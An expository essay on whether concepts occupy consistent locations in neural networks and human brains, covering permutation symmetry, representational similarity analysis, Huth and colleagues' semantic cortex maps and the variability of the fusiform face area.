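# Do Concepts Have Fixed Places in Neural Networks, and in Human Brains?

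## What it means for a concept to have a place

A neural network that has learned to recognise pictures or continue a text contains parts that respond to particular things, such as faces or years, and so does a human brain. A researcher who finds such a part can record where it is. But the part that responds to faces may or may not be in the same place if the same network is trained again from scratch, or in another person's brain.

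Mapping where concepts lie in a network is slow, but if a concept lay in the same place in every trained network, a map of one would serve for the next. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) consider both possibilities in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. If different networks learn the same features and circuits (a hypothesis called universality), researchers could perhaps compile something like a periodic table of circuits and look things up in it. If the details differ in every network, it makes little sense to spend months working them out by hand, and automated methods that start afresh each time would be a better use of time. The question also matters to neuroscientists, who often average scans over many people, because an average is informative only to the extent that the same function sits at roughly the same spot in everyone scanned.

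"Place" can mean several things, however, and the answer changes with the meaning.

### What researchers can observe

An artificial neural network calculates in layers, each made up of units (often called neurons). A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for some property of the input.

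Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs are good. A number called the seed determines the starting weights. Training the same design on the same data with a different seed usually produces a network that performs about as well but has quite different weights.

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network exactly, but nobody can do that in a living human brain. Much of the human evidence comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that this measure is indirect and trails the neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner gives one signal for each voxel, a millimetre-scale block of tissue that contains about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* Comparing "the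 same voxel" in two people therefore means comparing two large groups of cells.

### Why a unit's number means nothing

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. (Hidden units are those between the input and the output.) Unit 1 has incoming weights 2 and −1 and no bias. Unit 2 has incoming weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Both use ReLU. The output is 3 times the activation of unit 1 minus 2 times the activation of unit 2. For the input (3, 1) this gives:

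- unit 1: 2·3 − 1·1 = 5
- unit 2: 1·3 + 1·1 − 1 = 3
- output: 3·5 − 2·3 = 9

If the two units swap places and each keeps all its weights, the activations appear in the order 3, 5 and the outgoing weights in the order −2, 3. The output is still −2·3 + 3·5 = 9. It is also unchanged for every other input, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Moving only the incoming weights would have changed the output to 3·3 − 2·5 = −1. If unit 1 was the network's face detector, unit 2 is now the face detector, and no one could detect the change from the output alone.

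Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists it among a family of weight changes that preserve a network's function. A network can be written as W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Since σ applies the same rule to each unit separately, σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x). The reordered network computes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which equals W₂σ(W₁x) because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

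A layer of n units has n! equivalent orders, which comes to 2 for two units and 3,628,800 for ten. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. The paper notes that only the random seed determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches. The starting weights of all units in a layer normally come from the same random distribution, and training applies the same rule to each unit, so no position in the layer is favored over another.

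Hidden units keep the same position across separate training runs only about as often as they would by chance. In a random reordering of n units, each has a 1/n chance of keeping its position, so on average one does, whatever the layer's size. In about 37% of reorderings of a large layer, none does. In practice, the input and output layers are an exception because the data fix their order. The top left pixel, for example, goes to the same input unit in every run. The other exception is a copy of a finished network that is trained a little further. It starts with the old order, so its units can keep their positions.

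Unlike a hidden unit, a biological neuron has a physical location. Its fibres have a length, and each connection takes up room, uses energy and delays the signal. Two distant patches of cortex could swap places on a wiring diagram without changing any connection, but in a skull the swap would require many longer fibres. We would therefore expect cells that exchange many signals to lie close together. We would also expect brains to have similar layouts, because they grow from similar genetic instructions and the nerves from the eyes and ears enter at the same points. This makes it possible for a concept to have a fixed place in the brain, though it does not prove that any particular concept does. By contrast, a concept would have the same hidden-unit index across networks only by coincidence.

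A standard network does have one meaningful kind of position, the layer, because each layer works on what the earlier ones have produced. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* discusses attention heads, the components a language model uses to pass information from one word to another. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is.

### Where even the axes are arbitrary

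Rotation changes a concept's place more than reordering does. Transformers, the design behind current language models, pass a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and writes to it by adding the result of another matrix. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its individual coordinates should have no meaning of their own. If the whole space is rotated and the opposite rotation is built into every matrix that reads from it, the model computes exactly what it did before, but a concept that lay along coordinate 17 is now spread thinly across all the coordinates.

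They tried this on a language model with 200 million parameters (weights and biases), after replacing the one normalisation step that depends on the coordinates. They drew a random rotation and multiplied it, or its inverse, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation and rose by much less than the difference a new seed makes.

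The trick fails when a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units receive the sums 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Zhao and colleagues' catalogue gives the general form of this contrast. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two purely linear layers leaves the output unchanged, while a nonlinearity applied unit by unit still permits reordering the units but rules out rotations in general. (With ReLU, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, which changes how strongly the unit responds but not what it responds to.) The nonlinearity makes the units the natural axes of their layer, so it makes sense to ask what a single unit there responds to. There is less reason to expect a meaningful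 answer for a single coordinate in the residual stream.

In the same 200-million-parameter model, however, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each weight. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the special coordinates did not appear when a 12-million-parameter model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Adam's effect would not give concepts fixed places, though. It applies the same rule to every coordinate, so it can make a few stand out, but it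 gives no reason for the same ones to stand out in the next training run.

### Five levels of sameness

Two networks, or two brains, can thus represent a concept in ways that match more or less closely. The table divides these matches into five levels, roughly from strict to loose, with invented examples.

| Level | What the two systems share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | The unit index, or the anatomical coordinates | Unit 212 of layer 5 responds to years in both networks |
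| Same region or depth | The layer, or the neighbourhood of cortex, with the exact spot free to vary | The year unit is in layer 5 both times, once at 212 and once at 38 |
| Matching unit | A unit that responds to the same inputs, wherever it sits | Unit 212 of layer 5 and unit 90 of layer 7 respond to the same words |
| Matching subspace | The same information after a linear map, though no single units correspond | No unit in the other network tracks years, but a weighted sum of forty units does |
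| Same geometry | Which items are similar and which are different | Both networks place 1914 closer to 1915 than to "Tuesday" |

Gurnee and colleagues divide the question differently, into four kinds of universality: whether two networks give the same outputs, go through the same steps, represent the same information, and have single components that do the same specialised job. Only the last two concern anything like a place. Trott's list of ways two circuits can correspond includes when they appear in training. Attention heads that attend to the preceding word appeared at very similar points in training across nine seeds of the same model.

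Leaving behaviour out of the scale helps, because two systems can do the same thing and share none of the five levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the vision scientist David Marr, in which a cash register can add in decimal or in binary, with gears or with silicon.

### How researchers measure each level

Researchers can compare addresses in networks directly, as numbers. Brains differ in size and folding, so software first warps each scan to fit a standard template. Each location then has three coordinates that researchers can compare across people. The coordinates also show whether two spots are neighbours. In a network, the equivalent check is which layer the counterpart is in.

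To find a unit's counterpart in another network, researchers can run both networks on the same inputs, record all activations, and pick the unit in the second network whose activations correlate most strongly with those of the first unit. Gurnee and colleagues did this over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The highest of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they repeated the search after scrambling each layer of the second network with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation, and subtracted the result. The remainder is the part of the match specific to the individual units. Their procedure allows two units to share a counterpart. Ainsworth and colleagues instead give each unit its own partner, looking for the complete reordering that makes the two sets of activations as close as possible. Standard algorithms solve this problem exactly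 and quickly.

Even when no single unit in one system matches a unit in the other, a linear map may still connect the two systems. Researchers fit a matrix that predicts one system's activations from the other's on some of the inputs. They must then test it on the rest, because a map with enough free parameters can fit almost anything. A more demanding variant, called stitching, feeds the early layers of one network through a linear map into the late layers of another and checks whether the hybrid still works. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hybrid worked with minimal loss.

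Geometry needs no map between the systems at all. Suppose a network with two units gives the activations (1, 1) for a dog, (6, 1) for a cat and (1, 13) for a car. The distance between dog and cat is 5, between dog and car 12, and between cat and car √(5² + 12²) = 13. Put into a table, these numbers form a dissimilarity matrix:

| | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| cat | 5 | 0 | 13 |
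| car | 12 | 13 | 0 |

A second network gives (10, 1), (13, 5) and (0.4, 8.2) for the same three items. None of its units has the response profile of a unit in the first network, yet the distances are again 5, 12 and 13, because the second set of points is the first set rotated and shifted. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers build a matrix of these distances for each system and correlate the entries above the diagonal. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two patterns instead of the distance. With 100 items, there are 4,950 pairs. The matrix has one row per item, however many units or voxels were measured, so researchers can use RSA to compare a brain region with a network layer, or a mouse with a human, without having to specify which cell corresponds to which unit.

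The method is, however, sensitive to scale. Multiplying the first unit of the first network by ten moves the items to (10, 1), (60, 1) and (10, 13). A linear map recovers the old values perfectly, so no information is lost. But the distances are now 50, 12 and 51.4, the dog is closer to the car than to the cat, and the correlation with the old matrix is −0.37. This is why the five levels are only roughly ordered by strictness. Exactly matching distances would be stricter evidence than a matching subspace, since they would imply a rotation, which is a special kind of linear map. In practice, researchers require only that the distances correlate, which is a looser requirement.

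A deeper worry about geometry is that it can differ between networks that compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, using a matrix of similarities instead of the distances in the example above. Reordering the units leaves the matrix unchanged, but other changes that preserve the function alter it. The researchers trained tiny networks on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and then built larger versions with more units than the task requires. Versions that computed the same function for every possible input could have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and versions that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. The more spare units a network has, the more its geometry can vary without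 changing the function. The geometry can vary less under a rule that picks, among all equivalent sets of weights, the ones with the smallest overall size. Under suitable conditions, the rule makes the geometry unique, and features count in it according to what they contribute to the function. The proofs do not show how close a large trained model comes to those conditions.

### Where a concept can be read, and where it is used

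One simple way to produce such a mismatch is to add a third hidden unit to the small network above, one that responds to faces and has an outgoing weight of 0. The output for the input (3, 1) is still 9, and the outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged. Anyone who records the layer can now read off whether a face is present, and the new unit contributes to every distance in the dissimilarity matrix, but switching it off doesn't change the output. Theiss and colleagues added a unit of this kind to a network, duplicated it and rescaled the copies, which was enough to push the network's similarity matrix towards that of a network with a different function.

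So a concept can be readable at a place without being used there, and most methods for locating concepts establish only that it is readable. Gallant Lab's *Learning and implementing Voxelwise Encoding Models*, a guide from a neuroscience group, explains the usual inference. If features of a stimulus predict the activity in some part of the brain, one may conclude that some of the information in those features is represented in the brain. Decoding predicts the stimulus from the activity and supports the same kind of conclusion. All the measures behind the five levels have the same limitation, because they compare responses without testing whether those responses are used.

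To show that a system uses the information it contains, researchers have to intervene in it. In a network, they can set a unit to zero, or replace its activation with the value from another input, and see whether the output changes. In people, the comparable evidence comes from brain damage and electrical stimulation, which are rarer and far less exact. Trott notes that measurements of the heads that attend to the preceding word show only where those heads attend, and that only a causal intervention could show what they do.

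Experiments that interfere with a network have to account for spare copies. If unit 1 of the little network is replaced with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1.5 instead of 3, the output for (3, 1) is still 9. Removing one copy lowers the output only to 1.5, whereas removing the original unit would have lowered it to −6. A researcher who tests the units one at a time would find two units doing the same job and underestimate how much the output depends on them.

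## A map of word meanings in the cortex of seven people

The first case comes from the brain because a concept could have a fixed position there, whereas hidden units have no fixed positions to compare. For *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016), Huth, de Heer and colleagues played recorded stories to seven people in an MRI scanner and worked out which parts of each person's cortex responded to which kinds of words. They concluded that the layout "seems to be highly consistent across individuals", and other writers often cite the study for that claim.

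The listeners were five men and two women aged 25 to 32, and two of them were authors of the paper. Each heard ten stories of 10 to 15 minutes from The Moth Radio Hour, a programme in which people tell autobiographical stories to a live audience. The researchers set aside an eleventh story for testing. Including two authors probably did no harm, because they are unlikely to have been able to steer the responses of tens of thousands of voxels. The small number of listeners is a more serious limitation.

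Huth and colleagues fitted a separate model to every voxel in every person, a method known as voxel-wise modelling, instead of averaging the scans over people. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012) had used the method with films. They labelled scenes with 1,705 categories of objects and actions, and calculated how much each category raised or lowered each voxel's signal. A voxel's predicted response to a scene was the sum of these effects for everything in it. Huth's dissertation, *Semantic Representation in the Human Brain*, describes the outcome as broad gradients that cover a surprising amount of the cortex, with people sharing the main dimensions along which voxels differ.

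### From words to brain responses

A story has no ready-made list of categories, so the researchers represented each word's meaning numerically, using the words that tend to appear near it. In a large collection of text, they counted how often each of 10,470 words appeared within 15 words of each of 985 common words, such as "mother", "above" and "worry". This gave each of the 10,470 words a list of 985 numbers, called a word vector. The common words came from Wikipedia's List of 1000 Basic Words, which contained only 985 different words at the time. The text came mainly from 604 books, 2.4 million Wikipedia pages and 36 million Reddit comments. The researchers took logarithms of the counts and rescaled them so that frequent words would not dominate, then compared words by correlating their vectors. "Month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, and "month" and "tall" at −0.22.

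A regression then found the weights that best turn the word vectors into the measured signal of one voxel. If a voxel has a weight of 0.5 for "mother" and −0.2 for "above", and a word in the story has values of 2 and 1 on those entries, the two entries together add 0.5·2 − 0.2·1 = 0.8 to the predicted signal. The real model does this for all 985 entries at each of four delays (2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds), because blood flow lags behind neural activity. It also includes the rate of words, the rate of phonemes (speech sounds) and the 39 phonemes themselves. Without these, a voxel that responds only to fast speech could appear to respond to the topics people talk fast about.

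That makes 1,026 features and, with the delays, 4,104 weights for each voxel. The stories provided only 3,737 measurements, one every two seconds. With more unknowns than measurements, ordinary regression could fit any signal perfectly, including pure noise. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and tested the fitted model on the eleventh story. Every participant had heard this story twice, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with the average of the two recordings. Predictions were good in many parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex, regions that earlier studies had linked to word meaning. For one participant, the paper maps the correlations between predicted and measured signals on a colour scale that ends at 0.6.

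This test, applied to one brain at a time, shows that the topic of a story affects a voxel's signal in a regular way. A voxel in the same position in another person's brain could still respond to quite different topics.

### Four dimensions in common

Each voxel now had 985 meaning weights, far too many to inspect. Huth and colleagues took the 10,000 best-predicted voxels from each listener and applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the voxels' weights vary most. A voxel's position along a few of these directions can approximate its full list of weights.

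Some of the components might reflect the stories and not the brain. If the stories alternate between family scenes and descriptions of places, for example, the fitted weights will tend to vary along that contrast too. The researchers therefore computed the principal components of the stories themselves and tested whether the brain components explained more of the variation in the weights than these did. Six components passed this test in one listener, five in two, four in three and three in one. The researchers settled on four, since six of the seven listeners had at least that many.

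The largest of the four dimensions has social, emotional, violent and communal words at one end, and words for touch, sight, numbers and locations at the other. The second seems to separate perceptual words from words about the mind, work and time. The researchers call the third and fourth less clear. To make the space easier to read, they sorted the words that fit it best into 12 groups and labeled each group by hand, using labels such as "numeric", "temporal" or "social".

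The shared components show that the listeners' brains distinguish words along similar lines, but not that they do so in the same places. Principal components analysis ignores where a voxel is, so it would have returned the same four dimensions even if one listener's voxels had been scattered at random over the cortex. This result therefore belongs near the loose end of the scale in the first section.

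The first evidence about location came from visually comparing the maps. The researchers coloured each voxel by its position on the first three dimensions and flattened each cortex into a sheet. The sheets resemble one another. In *Words On The Brain*, written for Discover magazine, the blogger Neuroskeptic judged the maps "very similar" from "just eyeballing this". To measure the resemblance, the researchers needed a way to compare maps that are similar but not identical.

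### An atlas held together by springs

Huth, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) explain in *PrAGMATiC* why they did not warp all seven brains to a common template and compare them point by point. That method assumes that anatomy and function match perfectly and treats every departure as noise, yet even the primary visual area differs considerably in size between people. Matching voxels by their responses alone predicts new data well, but it would work equally well if the brains' layouts had nothing in common, so it can't show whether people share a layout.

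PrAGMATiC, the algorithm they devised, is intermediate between the two. It divides the cortex into areas by assigning each point to the nearest of a set of centres. All points in an area share a response profile, which in the story study is a position on the four dimensions. Each area's profile is the same for everyone, but the location of its centre can vary from person to person.

Imaginary springs stop the centres from wandering anywhere they like. Each centre has springs to its neighbours and to landmarks in the brain, and each spring has a natural length that all participants share. The cost of an arrangement is

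E = (β/2) · Σ Kᵢⱼ (dᵢⱼₛ − Lᵢⱼ)²

Here dᵢⱼₛ is the distance between centres i and j along the cortical surface of person s, Lᵢⱼ is the shared natural length, Kᵢⱼ is the stiffness of the spring and β sets the overall weight given to stretching. The sum runs over all springs and all people. If a spring has a natural length of 30 millimetres, a person whose two centres lie 33 millimetres apart adds 3² = 9 to the sum, and one whose centres lie 36 millimetres apart adds 6² = 36. The probability of an arrangement falls exponentially as the sum grows, so small shifts reduce it only slightly, while large ones quickly become very unlikely.

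A second penalty measures how far the response profile at each point of the real cortex is from the profile of the area that contains it. To learn, the algorithm draws several possible arrangements for each person, checks which fit that person's data best, and slightly adjusts the shared lengths and profiles to make such arrangements more probable. It repeats this thousands of times.

Huth and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simpler problem, with scans of 12 people who wiggled their fingers or toes, moved their mouths, spoke silently or moved their eyes. After they fitted the algorithm to 11 of them, the borders of the hand areas closely matched borders drawn manually. With many areas, however, the algorithm tended to fit the spring lengths at the expense of the data and bunched the centres together far from any landmark. They solved this with a small correction to the spring lengths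 for each person, which further loosens the constraint from the springs.

The story atlas used 19 known functional regions as landmarks to tie the map to each brain. The researchers had located these regions in each listener with separate scans. They fitted the atlas ten times from different random starts and kept the best fit, which has 192 areas in the left hemisphere and 128 in the right. Many of these areas do not respond to meaning, because the algorithm has to cover the whole cortex, including the parts that handle movement and vision. The researchers kept only the areas where word meaning predicted the signal significantly better than word rate and phonemes did, which were 77 in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right.

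These counts are approximate. The second-best of the ten versions looks very similar to the best one overall, but it divides at least one stretch of cortex into four areas instead of three, and each version has a few areas that the other lacks. In his dissertation, Huth used an earlier form of the analysis and got about 230 areas instead of 140.

### How well six people predict the seventh

The atlas itself is weak evidence that people's maps agree, because the algorithm assumes a common layout and would produce an atlas even from unrelated brains. It also starts with nearly the same arrangement for everyone, because purely random starts could leave part of the map mirrored in some people, an error the algorithm rarely corrects.

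A better test is to predict the map of someone whose story responses were not used in the fitting. Huth and colleagues built atlases from six listeners and applied them to the seventh, using only that person's anatomy and the positions of the landmarks. They then compared the transferred map's predicted responses with the real ones, and repeated this for every listener.

The predictions improved quickly as the number of areas rose from 8 to 128, and more slowly after that. They stopped improving significantly at 192 areas in the left hemisphere and 128 in the right, so the final atlas uses those numbers. The extra areas would not have improved predictions for a new brain if the listeners had shared only a very coarse division, such as a social zone and a perceptual zone. A hemisphere has very roughly 1,000 square centimetres of cortex, so 192 areas would average about 5 square centimetres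 each. With seven people and this method, the study could detect shared detail only down to patches of about that size, so finer agreement may exist.

The predictions were weak. The researchers plot average performance on an axis that runs only from −0.02 to 0.1. If these values are correlations, as prediction scores are elsewhere in the paper, even the best corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the signal. The average is low partly because it apparently covers the whole cortex, including large parts that do not respond to the meaning of a story in anyone. Averages over large areas also obscure voxels that are predicted well. In a later study of films, *Behavioral correlates of cortical semantic representations modeled by word vectors*, the mean accuracy for a brain region was at most 0.37, while single voxels in the same data reached about 0.7. Noise in fMRI also limits any prediction.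 Still, the map cannot be laid over a stranger's brain to read off what each spot does.

A better measure of how closely the atlas fits individuals is the share of variation it explains in their semantic maps. When the atlas was fitted to all seven listeners, that share was 37–47%, measured on the four shared dimensions. This doesn't show how well the atlas would predict a new person's map, because it was fitted to these same maps. Even with that advantage, it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, which must come from some mixture of measurement noise, differences within the areas, and layouts particular to one person. The abstract's "seem to be consistent" fits this evidence better than "are consistent", the wording in a summary on the website of Gallant Lab, where the researchers worked.

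On the scale from the first section, the result supports the second level, the same region. It cannot support the first, the same address, because the algorithm lets every area move and change size. The test compared maps with different numbers of areas, not movable areas with fixed ones. As far as this study shows, people share a set of areas and the order in which those areas adjoin. For example, around the angular gyrus, a fold towards the back of the parietal lobe, areas that respond to social, emotional and mental words form a core, surrounded by areas that respond to visual, tactile and numeric words.

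### Domains instead of concepts

The atlas also gives little information about single concepts. It describes each area by four numbers, so it can't distinguish words that are close together on those four dimensions. Neuroskeptic, discussing mind reading, points out that one might be able to tell from such a map whether someone is thinking of "child" or "yellow", but hardly whether the thought is "son" or "daughter", or "blue" or "yellow". A reader looking for the place of "year" would find areas that respond to words about time.

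Each domain of related words has many areas in the cortex, and most of those areas respond to other things as well. Social words, for example, have areas in the temporal lobe, on the outer and inner surfaces of the parietal lobe, and in a long strip of the prefrontal cortex, in both hemispheres. One small area on the right, above and behind the ear, responds to "family", "home" and "mother", according to Science News' *Words’ meanings mapped in the brain*. But it would be wrong to call this area the place where the brain keeps "mother", because the area responds to many other words in the same domain, and that domain appears in dozens of spots.

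Even the borders between areas may be an artefact of the method. Huth and colleagues name as a limitation that PrAGMATiC treats every area as uniform inside, although many maps in the cortex seem to change gradually. The film study had found smooth gradients with the same basic method. But the algorithm used for the stories could only produce patches, so the two studies don't show that spoken stories produce patches while films produce gradients. To test this, Huth and colleagues suggest in the 2015 paper replacing the rule that gives each point to its nearest centre with a smooth blend between centres, and seeing which version explains the data better. If the blend did, it would make little sense to ask which area a domain belongs to, though one could still ask whether the gradients run the same way in different people.

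### Whether the map is a map of meaning

Another objection is that the voxels may be responding to things that accompany the words' meanings. The word vectors record which words occur near each other, which can correlate with what a listener imagines or feels. A passage about a stadium may lead the listener to imagine a large space, and a passage about a violent father may cause alarm. Word vectors would predict the activity of a voxel that responds to the imagined space or to the alarm, even if that voxel didn't represent the meaning of any word.

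Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) make a more general version of this criticism in *Does the brain represent words?* They discuss studies that work in the opposite direction, reconstructing word or sentence vectors from brain activity. They write that such studies rest on an unspoken assumption that the brain converts language into one shared semantic space and then draws on it for many different tasks. To test how much the method can reveal, they extended an existing sentence-decoding experiment to language models built for very different tasks. The standard evaluations failed to distinguish between the models, so success with any one of them is poor evidence that the brain represents language in that model's way. They conclude that the studies leave open what the representations contain and how the brain produces and uses them.

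Huth and colleagues controlled for some alternative explanations. Besides word rate and phonemes, they included measures of physiological and emotional factors in the regression and found that these had no effect on the estimated meaning weights. That makes simple arousal an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't address imagery. They also point out that anyone can fit a richer model of meaning to the same data and compare its predictions with theirs. This is a reasonable answer, because finding which set of features predicts the signal best is more informative than finding that one set beats chance. But the comparison can only identify the best of the models that people have tried.

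The objection affects the labels more than the finding about place. Even if the "locational" areas really respond to imagined scenes, they still lie in similar neighbourhoods in the seven listeners, and only the label would be wrong. *Behavioral correlates of cortical semantic representations modeled by word vectors*, a film study that used several kinds of word vector, supports this reading. The regions where its predictions succeeded were highly consistent across types of vector, numbers of dimensions and sets of films. The choice of vectors therefore seems to matter little for where in the cortex the predictions work, so success in a region is no reason to prefer one kind of vector.

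Huth and colleagues thought it notable that their atlas is roughly symmetrical, with areas for the same domains in both hemispheres. Studies of people with brain damage, however, suggest that word meaning depends mostly on the left hemisphere. The researchers propose that the right hemisphere may respond more strongly to stories than to the isolated words and short phrases used in most experiments. It is also possible that the right hemisphere contains information about meaning that isn't needed for understanding words, much like a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, and we cannot tell from scans of healthy listeners which explanation is correct.

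### A larger sample, and a narrower map

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, repeated the approach with 19 native English speakers. They also used Moth stories, more than 11 hours in total, but gave different people different stories so that they could cover more words. Their vectors had 300 numbers and came from word2vec, a program that learns to predict which words occur near a given word.

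They then combined the recordings of all 19 people and fitted one model for the whole group, which Huth and colleagues had avoided doing. The model had a single set of weights for each of 59,421 voxels, which only makes sense if a voxel at a given position in one brain corresponds to the voxel at that position in the others. It predicted responses in large parts of both hemispheres, and it also worked on a new story of about seven minutes. If the layouts had been unrelated, it should have predicted little or nothing, so this is some evidence that people share a layout, at least roughly. It doesn't show how far individuals depart from that layout, because the researchers averaged the responses to the new story over all listeners before testing the prediction.

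Zhang and colleagues used this model to predict responses to more than 9,000 words in nine categories, including tools, animals, places and emotions. They report that the categories occupy widespread, overlapping patterns rather than separate regions. Even when they labelled each voxel with its strongest category, every category still covered scattered regions. I think the apparent conflict with the 140-area atlas is mostly a difference in description, because the atlas's areas usually respond to several domains each, so the domains overlap there too.

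The two studies differ more clearly on the hemispheres. Huth and colleagues saw rough symmetry between them, but Zhang and colleagues found that concrete categories such as tools and plants had more voxels in the left hemisphere, and abstract ones such as emotion and change had more in the right.

How much of the cortex a meaning map covers evidently depends on the method as well as the brain. *Independency of Coding for Affective Similarities and for Word Co-occurrences* (2023) looked for places where words that occur in similar contexts also have similar patterns of brain activity, and found them only in the upper outer part of the temporal lobe. It suggests that an influential earlier study may have found a wider spread because that study described words by how often they occur with 25 verbs such as "see", "hear" and "eat", which would favour the sensory and motor regions. That can't explain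 the wide spread in the story studies, since Zhang and colleagues also used 300 numbers learned from text and still found responses across both hemispheres.

### Shared anatomy or shared upbringing

Huth and colleagues offer two explanations for the agreement they found. Innate wiring, or the cell types and layers in each part of the cortex, may restrict where the brain can represent a given kind of meaning. Alternatively, the listeners may have developed similar maps from similar experiences, since all seven grew up and went to school in Western industrial societies.

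If the map depends mostly on anatomy, someone raised in a very different society should have much the same one, but if it depends mostly on experience, maps should differ as people's lives do, perhaps more in some domains than in others. Huth and colleagues say that finding out would require participants from more diverse backgrounds. The later study had a larger sample, 19 native English speakers, but it does little to show which explanation is right.

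## The face area and other category regions of visual cortex

The maps of word meaning cannot show whether people share a layout because their brains grow alike or because their lives are alike. Visual cortex allows a better test. Several patches there each respond mainly to one category of picture, and researchers can find them with a short scan. One of the categories, written words, is too recent for the brain to have evolved a place for them. The patch that responds to faces is probably the strongest case of a category with a regular place in the human brain.

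### Finding the face area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, compared the brain's response to faces with its response to assorted common objects. In 12 of the 15 people they tested, faces produced significantly more activity in a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain just above the cerebellum. About half the people showed the patch only on the right side and the others on both, according to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*.

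A stronger response to faces than to objects could have many causes. Faces belong to living things, they may hold attention better, and people usually look at them to tell individuals apart, which takes finer distinctions than telling a spoon from a car. Kanwisher and colleagues therefore marked the patch in each person and ran new tests on it. In five people, it responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands, even when people had to compare each picture with the one before, which made them pay close attention to the hands too.

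Marking the patch first also reduced the risk of false positives, because the patch then needed only one test. A scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, and if each is tested separately, dozens will pass a 1-in-1,000 test by chance.

In the same year, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, found a similar result using flowers as the comparison. Flowers activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides when shown among meaningless shapes, but not when shown among other objects. A smaller region, mainly on the right, responded only to faces.

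The face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to anything else, for example with a 2% rise in the signal instead of 1%, according to *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010). *Location and spatial profile of category-specific regions in human extrastriate cortex* (2006) reports that this preference for faces drops off quite sharply outside the region's borders, rather than declining gradually over centimetres of cortex.

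It is less certain whether the region represents the concept "face" or a kind of visual shape. Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, trained a small artificial network to sort pictures into six categories, such as roses and sports cars. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, although nothing in it represented what a rose is. Selective responses to a category can therefore arise from visual features alone. But Kanwisher notes that imagining a face with closed eyes also activates the face area, which would not happen if the area responded only to input from the eyes.

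### How far it moves from person to person

Zhen, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying interindividual variability and asymmetry of face-selective regions*, measured how these regions varied among 202 students in Beijing. The students watched short film clips of faces, scenes and objects. The researchers warped each brain scan to a standard template and outlined the regions that responded more to faces than to objects.

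| | Right face area | Left face area |
|---|---|---|
| People in whom they found it | 198 of 202 | 187 of 202 |
| Standard deviation of the peak, left to right | 4 mm | 3 mm |
| Standard deviation of the peak, back to front | 6 mm | 7 mm |
| Standard deviation of the peak, bottom to top | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| Mean volume (standard deviation) | 3.70 cm³ (3.32) | 2.44 cm³ (2.39) |
| Largest share of people whose area includes the same voxel | 64% | 44% |

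In the right hemisphere, a person's peak typically lies √(4² + 6² + 5²) ≈ 8.8 mm from the group average when the variation in all three directions is combined. The peaks of two people picked at random are typically √2 times that distance apart, or about 12 mm. A ball with the mean volume of the right face area would be about 19 mm across, so two people's areas can easily overlap without coinciding. Size varies even more than position, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean.

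Error in locating the peaks can explain little of this variation between people. *Within-subject reproducibility of category-specific visual activation with functional MRI* (Peelen, 2005) reports that when six people were scanned again after three weeks, the peaks of four category areas had moved by an average of 2.9 mm. Imperfect alignment of the brains could add to the differences between people, but Zhen and colleagues point out that functional regions still vary considerably when researchers align brains by their folds, which is arguably more accurate.

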